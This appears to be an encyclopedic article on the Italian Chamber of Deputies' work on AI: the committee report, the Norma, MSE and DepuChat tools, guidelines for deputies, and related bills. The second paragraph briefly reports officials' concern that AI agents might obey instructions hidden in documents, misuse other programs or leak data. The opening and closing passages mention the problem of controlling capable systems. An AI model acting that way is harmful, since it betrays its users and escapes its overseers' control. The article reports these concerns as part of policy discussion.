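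The committee's second aim extended to AI's consequences for the stability of democracies, although a committee for parliamentary documentation could reasonably concentrate on software that summarises bills. The problem of controlling advanced AI was not obscure. In November 2023 Italy had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised unintended problems of control as a risk of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave evidence to the inquiry, but the summaries of their hearings do not mention this problem. The IPU appears to consider it a matter for parliaments, since it has organised an event titled *Extreme risks from AI: the parliamentary role in setting limits*.

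A milder form of the problem has since reached parliamentary offices with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as searching a database, drafting a note and sending it. Officials at the IPU's meeting in May 2026 considered agents harder to govern than current generative AI tools. An agent might obey instructions hidden in a document, misuse another program or leak data. The officials recommended that parliaments have rules and independent oversight in place before introducing agents. The committee's principles still apply, but an official who sees only the result of twenty steps will find it hard to answer for all of them.

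### The presentation and the response

The committee presented the report at the Chamber on 14 February 2024. Lorenzo Fontana, the Chamber's President and a member of the right-wing League, opened the event. He said AI should not replace people and had to remain a tool that serves humanity "and not vice versa". The news agency ANSA reports that he also wanted Italy's institutions to bring their projects together and develop a shared national approach. Agenzia Vista recorded him saying that he expected AI to improve efficiency and productivity in specific areas of work. Benanti, Cucchiara and Misuraca spoke about the ethical and technical background, and the committee launched its call for proposals.

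Ascani described the committee's position as deeply balanced, "né apocalittici né integrati" (neither apocalyptic nor integrated). The phrase alludes to *Apocalittici e integrati*, a 1964 book by the Italian scholar and novelist Umberto Eco about comics, television and other mass culture. Eco's "apocalyptics" thought mass culture was ruining real culture, while the "integrated" welcomed it without much thought. Eco criticised both for judging mass culture as a whole instead of studying how particular works functioned and affected their audience.

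The allusion suits the report's tone, since the committee took both the benefits and the dangers seriously. It suits the plan less well, because all three stages concern where to introduce AI, and the committee did not compare AI with other ways of improving the same work, such as hiring more researchers.

The news site Blitz Quotidiano made a cruder version of this objection a few days later. It said that algorithms would help politicians write laws, and asked whether some of the best-paid politicians in the world were unable to write clear ones themselves, even with dozens of assistants and officials. This was unfair, because the plan begins with research files and leaves decisions to people. Blitz Quotidiano accepted that analysing large numbers of documents could be useful, but asked what the purpose was beyond that. The question was reasonable, because the committee had not estimated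 how much time AI would save or said which faults in the existing files it would correct.

Otherwise the report seems to have attracted little attention. Legal scholars have written about AI in parliaments, but not much about this document. Verrigno thinks Italy's parliament stands out for seeking a balance between AI's power and its own constitutional role, a judgement close to Ascani's. However, Verrigno's introduction does not mention the committee's report, and instead refers readers to guidelines on AI in parliaments that the IPU and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, published later in 2024.

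Timing probably affected the report's reception. Ten weeks after its presentation, the Chamber's industry committee approved conclusions based on evidence from 88 speakers, and the EU adopted the AI Act that spring. These gave anyone interested in AI policy fuller and more current documents to read.

Other parliaments have shown more interest in the Chamber's software than in its report. The Chamber's program for sorting amendments attracted attention at an IPU seminar in October 2023, before the report was published. In May 2026 the Chamber hosted the IPU's meeting on AI in Rome, which it organised jointly with the IPU and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. Its role as host shows that it has some standing in the field, though the IPU's account does not connect the meeting with the report.

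## What the Chamber built and what Ascani has argued since

The Supervisory Committee opened its call for proposals on 14 February 2024, the day it presented the report, and gave entrants until 31 May. The call had one part for each stage of the report's plan: tools for the Chamber's offices, tools for deputies and ideas for informing the public.

### The competition

The Camera dei deputati's *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa* invited postgraduate students, individual researchers, university centres and research institutes to take part, but not companies. According to its *FAQ* on the call, undergraduates and master's students could not enter, and non-profit organisations could play only a marginal part. But entrants could use paid services such as the one OpenAI sells to developers. A university could therefore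 win with a program that ran on an American company's model, although the judges would look at what the university had added.

Entrants had to supply a prototype, a feasibility analysis and a way of measuring results for the first two parts, but only a written description for the third. The prizes were €10,000 for each of the first two winners and €5,000 for the third. These sums could hardly cover the work, so the main attraction was probably the chance that the Chamber would develop the idea.

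A technical panel could award up to 24 points, four for each of six features: combining text with images, audio and video; the number of languages; links to sources; charts and images; placing information in time and space; and accuracy. The committee could add up to 12 points for quality. The call described reliability and the containment of hallucinations as essential, but accuracy carried the same weight as the number of languages. A tool that scored zero for accuracy and full marks for everything else would have received 20 technical points, one more than a tool with full marks for accuracy and three points for each of the other features. The committee could have used its 12 points to correct such a result, but a minimum score for accuracy would have been safer.

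Universities and research centres submitted 28 projects, as 9colonne's *Generative AI arrives at the Chamber for deputies offices and citizens* reports. The committee chose three, and the Chamber's administration turned them into tools that Lorenzo Fontana and Ascani presented on 9 July 2025.

| Tool | Original project and its makers | Intended users | Stage of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | Legislab, by the Polytechnic University of Milan | The Chamber's offices, and later anyone | First |
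| Macchina Scrittura Emendamenti (MSE, "amendment-writing machine") | GEN-AI-4-LEX-B, by the University of Bologna with LUISS, the National Research Council and the universities of Verona and Turin | Deputies | Second |
| DepuChat | DepuChat, by Roma Tre University and the University of Florence | Members of the public | Third |

### Norma, MSE and DepuChat

A January 2026 dossier from the Italian Senate includes the Chamber's own description of the tools. Norma answers questions about lawmaking, such as how many decree-laws have lapsed, with text, a table or a chart. (A decree-law is an urgent government measure that lapses unless parliament converts it into law within sixty days.) The figures come from the Chamber's Observatory on Legislation, which uses them in its monthly and annual reports. They cover the parliament elected in 2018 and the current one.

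This is only a small part of what the committee wanted from the first stage. The call particularly emphasized comparisons with foreign law, for instance. Norma saves officials some counting, but most of their work is reading. Counting is still a sensible place to begin, because officials can check the figures against their own records. Ascani told a conference at the Chamber on 12 June 2025 that Norma could eventually help draft research files across the administration, according to Taglialatela (2025), in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale*.

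MSE has two parts. The first helps deputies write amendments, which have to follow set formulas, such as "in Article 2, paragraph 1, replace 'thirty days' with 'sixty days'". The deputy decides on the change, and the software puts it into the required form with links to the relevant laws. The deputy can then send the amendment for signature and submission, and the Chamber's older program helps officials put it in order with the rest. Officials spend less time correcting badly written amendments.

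The second part is a chatbot that answers questions about a bill using the Chamber's research files and the written submissions of people who gave evidence to committees. It gives a link for each statement. The Chamber calls this information "certified", a term that fits the research files better than the submissions. If a business association writes that a tax will eliminate 10,000 jobs, the Chamber can certify that the document is genuine but not that the figure is right. The chatbot has to attribute each such claim to its source, which the models that summarised the inquiry's evidence often failed to do.

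In January 2026, the Chamber described only one of the three tools, MSE, as already in use. The deputies' tool therefore seems to have come into use before the one for officials, although the plan put the offices first. This matters little for amendments, because officials check them anyway. But MSE does not yet do everything the call asked for. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the original project as a way of drafting legislation and checking that it fits with existing law, and the call also mentioned motions and questions. A deputy who wants help with a question to a minister may still turn to a commercial chatbot.

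A tool that makes amendments easier to write could lead to more of them, which would use up some of the time it saves. Verrigno has a deeper concern, arguing that this technology radically changes the amendment as an institution, parliament itself and some principles of the constitutional system. Nobody can judge how far MSE has done this without knowing how many deputies use it and for what.

DepuChat answers questions about what deputies have done, drawing on parliamentary records, bills, motions, questions, and details of deputies' elections and positions. When someone asks about anything else, it politely steers them back to the subject. The Chamber's list of sources does not separately mention deputies' individual votes, which the Chamber publishes on its website and many voters would probably ask about first.

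DepuChat worried Ascani more than the other two. At the June conference she said that hallucinations remain a risk even when a system can use only the Chamber's documents, and that an error would undermine a tool meant to hold deputies to account. Anna Makanju had given the inquiry a similar view, and Mattia De Rosa a more confident one. Readers can check each answer against the links provided with it, but the links are little help in noticing omissions.

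Ascani also said that outside groups would try to expose weaknesses in the prototypes. The Chamber's description, seven months later, includes no results from these tests, no error rates and no user numbers. Entrants for the first two parts had to propose ways of measuring results, so the Chamber should be able to produce some of these figures.

### Guidelines for deputies

The Chamber regulated its own administration first, adopting a code of conduct on generative AI in April 2024. The code requires a risk analysis for new projects and suitable training for staff who use the technology. Deputies had no equivalent code. At the June 2025 conference, the journalist Riccardo Luna said some of them were probably already using chatbots to write amendments or speeches. Luciano Violante, a former President of the Chamber, thought the administration was ahead and deputies were often the weak point.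 He wanted the leaders of the parliamentary groups to organise training for them.

The committee began examining guidelines for deputies and their staff at the end of July 2026, at a meeting that Zazoom's *il Comitato di vigilanza sulla documentazione avvia l’esame delle linee guida* (2026) had announced for the 30th. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report of 2 August, gives September as the planned adoption date. The committee missed that date by more than two months, and Zazoom's *Camera* (2026) reported the adoption on 2 December.

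Under the draft's four basic rules, deputies should always keep human control over what AI produces, keep confidential material out of public AI systems, check sources and generated information, and be open about using AI when it has significantly affected material meant for the outside world. Zazoom's *Controllo umano e autori sempre responsabili dei contenuti* (2026), which summarises an article in Il Sole 24 Ore, emphasises that authors remain responsible for the content of legislation even when AI helps to produce it.

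The committee developed the 56-page final text with universities and scientific experts. Briotti's *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all’utilizzo* (Blitz Quotidiano, 2026) gives the fullest account.

**Confidentiality.** Deputies should not give chatbots confidential data, drafts they have not tabled, political strategies or details of private negotiations. The information could end up on foreign servers, or a company could use it to train a commercial model. This is probably the most useful rule, since a deputy can follow it without knowing how a model works. But it relies on somebody choosing what to paste into a chatbot, and an AI agent with access to a deputy's mailbox could read the drafts there without anyone making that choice.

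The guidelines explain how to write precise requests and give 18 questions to ask before, during and after using AI to prevent hallucinations and distortions. Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l’uso* (2026), a summary of an article in the magazine Formiche, specifically mentions the error of invented quotations or references in parliamentary questions. Eighteen checks are reasonable for a bill, but a deputy who wants a three-line reply to a constituent will probably skip most of them. A shorter list for everyday tasks would be more likely to become a habit.

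Deputies should declare when AI has generated content they publish, and always label deepfakes and other synthetic material. The first duty is harder to apply. The draft required a declaration only when AI's effect was significant, and deputies could reasonably disagree about whether to declare a speech with one machine-written paragraph, or one that follows a machine's outline but has had every sentence rewritten.

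The guidelines invite each deputy to adopt an internal policy for training and guiding staff. Assistants do much of the drafting in a deputy's office, so rules that covered only deputies would leave out many of the people who use chatbots.

The guidelines recommend using an ordinary search engine instead of AI to find photographs and well-known facts, partly to save the water and energy that data centres use. This advice may be hard to follow, since search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results.

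### Whether the guidelines bind anyone

The guidelines appear to have no legal force over deputies. Zazoom's summary uses "forbid", but Briotti writes that deputies are "invited" to adopt a policy and mentions no penalties. The committee directs the offices that produce documentation and has no disciplinary authority over elected members, which also suggests that the rules are voluntary. A deputy who ignores the guidelines must still obey ordinary law, such as data protection law.

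Bresciani and Palmirani (2025), in *AI Act and National Parliaments*, argue that the AI Act applies to national parliaments but imposes relatively minimal obligations on them, so each parliament has to protect its own work. The Chamber has chosen to do this by persuasion, which can work if party groups and colleagues expect deputies to comply. It would work better if voters could also hold deputies to the guidelines, but the committee published them on the Chamber's internal portal, so people outside cannot easily compare a deputy's conduct with the text.

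The committee also promised a regularly updated information platform for deputies and their staff. The platform could matter as much as the rules, because advice about particular AI products goes out of date quickly.

### The bill on elections

Ascani has tried to make labelling a legal duty for everyone. She tabled her first bill, *Disposizioni per assicurare la trasparenza nella pubblicazione e diffusione di contenuti* (Ascani, Casu and colleagues, 2023), on 25 October 2023, while the inquiry was still running. On 23 January 2025 she and 24 other Democratic Party deputies tabled a stricter one for election campaigns, C. 2212, *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni*. In it, Ascani, Braga and colleagues (2025) write that the committee's hearings had helped them think about what generative AI could do to democracies.

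They give three examples. California had passed three laws against deceptive AI content before the 2024 American elections. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, had shared a fake recording in which Kamala Harris seemed to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". And in December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election, finding that someone had manipulated the vote through opaque uses of digital technology and AI.

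The Harris recording is the best argument for the bill, since a label would have shown listeners that she never said those words. Romania is a weaker argument because, by the bill's account, the European Commission's questions there concerned a platform's recommendation system and coordinated fake activity. Labels on AI-generated videos would not stop a network of fake accounts from promoting genuine videos.

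The bill would work as follows:

1. From the day an election or referendum is called, nobody may create or spread deceptive or manipulated AI content aimed at voters.
2. AI-generated campaign content must carry a watermark and a visible notice at its beginning and end.
3. AGCOM, the communications authority, can fine offenders, order internet providers to block domain names and addresses, and require a public notice that the content is false.
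4. A victim can ask a website or platform to remove the content, sending a copy of the request to AGCOM. If nothing happens within 24 hours, AGCOM orders a block without hearing the other side, and the recipients have 30 minutes to comply.
5. Anyone who spreads such content in order to distort a campaign or its result faces one to four years in prison.

Broadcasters and news publications may show such material for information or satire if they make clear that it may not be authentic. The exception seems to leave out a private person who posts a labelled joke about a candidate on social media. That person would have to argue that the label keeps the joke from being deceptive, but the ban also covers "manipulated" content.

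The emergency procedure has to be fast. If a fake appears on Friday evening, the platform can leave it up until Saturday evening before AGCOM steps in, and Italians usually vote on Sunday. But a candidate could abuse a fast procedure by claiming that an embarrassing but genuine recording was fake and having it blocked until the polls closed. The bill guarantees a right of complaint, which may come too late to help. AGCOM would also have to judge such recordings with no new public money beyond a share of the fines.

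Blocking a domain works against a website that exists to spread fakes, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single video on X, where the Harris recording circulated, because it would also block everyone else's posts. The bill allows internet addresses to be blocked only if they are used solely for illegal activity. This sensibly protects other users but leaves AGCOM with much less power over the largest platforms.

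The Constitutional Affairs Committee decided on 18 February 2026 to recommend that the Chamber reject the bill. Paolo Emilio Russo was the rapporteur, according to the title page of the version for the full Chamber, Ascani, Braga and colleagues' *Modifica alla legge 4 aprile 1956, n. 212, e altre disposizioni* (2026). The Camera dei deputati records that the committee on transport and telecommunications had finished its own examination the same day. The full Chamber can still vote on a bill after a negative report, but an opposition bill has little chance against the governing parties. C. 2212 does not appear to have become law.

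Ascani has since proposed broader protection with Democratic Party leader Elly Schlein and other colleagues. *Disposizioni per la tutela dell’identità personale* would protect people's identity against images, audio and video made or altered with AI or other software, whether or not an election is under way.

The rejection of C. 2212 and the adoption of the guidelines came less than ten months apart. The Supervisory Committee, which includes deputies from both government and opposition parties, asks deputies to label deepfakes voluntarily. The majority would not accept Ascani's version, which AGCOM and the criminal courts would have enforced.

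### Algorithmic transparency and Law 132

Ascani's other dispute with the government concerned Italy's general law on AI. The Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025) records that the Chamber's transport and industry committees began examining the government's bill together on 16 April 2025, with the undersecretary Alessio Butti present. The opposition wanted to change the bill from its opening definitions onwards. On 28 May the committees discussed aligning the definition of an AI system with the AI Act's, and Ascani spoke on one of the amendments. The Camera dei deputati's record also includes a complaint that neither the rapporteurs nor the government wanted to change the text.

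In a speech on the bill, quoted in a dossier by the Democratic Party's group in the Chamber (Deputati PD), Ascani argued that technology is not neutral, because somebody has put its numbers in order. Her party had therefore pressed for transparency about algorithms and how developers train them. She said she did not understand why the government kept refusing, and asked whether it was answering to Italians or to a friend outside Europe who used his social network to dictate the law. She did not name him, but Musk fits the description.

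The refusal has more ordinary explanations. The stronger one is that the AI Act already applies directly in Italy and has its own transparency requirements. Further Italian requirements could have conflicted with it, or burdened Italian developers more than their foreign competitors. Governments also often resist amendments because both houses of Italy's parliament must approve the same text, so a change can send a bill back. That explanation is weaker here, since the deputies expected this bill to return to the Senate in any case.

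The result was *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025. Its first article promotes the "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI, which is less than Ascani wanted. A company that tells job applicants that software has sorted their applications is using AI transparently, even if it does not explain how the software ranked them or what data it learned from. Ascani's amendments addressed those two points.

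She was right about the problem, but Italy alone has little power to make an American company explain how it trained a model. The European Union, with a far larger market, is better placed to demand that explanation.

### Public research and concentrated power

Ascani had warned in her speech on the AI bill against Italy becoming a colony of digital empires. She returned to the subject in November 2026 at the World e-Parliament Conference at the European Parliament in Brussels. She said that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the data, computing power and talent that determine how AI develops. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that she called for strong universities and solid public research so that knowledge does not stay in private laboratories.

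The Chamber's competition was a small step in this direction, since it gave the work to universities. But researchers who build a good amendment tool on somebody else's model still depend on the model's owner. Strong public research would at least give governments people who can tell them when a supplier's claims are wrong.

Ascani also said that protecting young people was only half of the task, and that the other half was up to schools, which needed investment, above all in teachers. For women, she stressed equal access to technology and the fight against deepfakes and against prejudice in the sources that AI uses.

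Ascani has made no known public statement on losing control of advanced AI, or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The risks she listed in June 2025 were social control, privacy, jobs, the protection of children, democracy and the quality of information. She proposed admitting AI "with the rules we choose" rather than trying to stop it. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that in August 2026 she said AI must support and never replace the judgement of the person using it. Under that principle a deputy should read a draft before signing it, but the principle does not cover a system that acts against its users' instructions.
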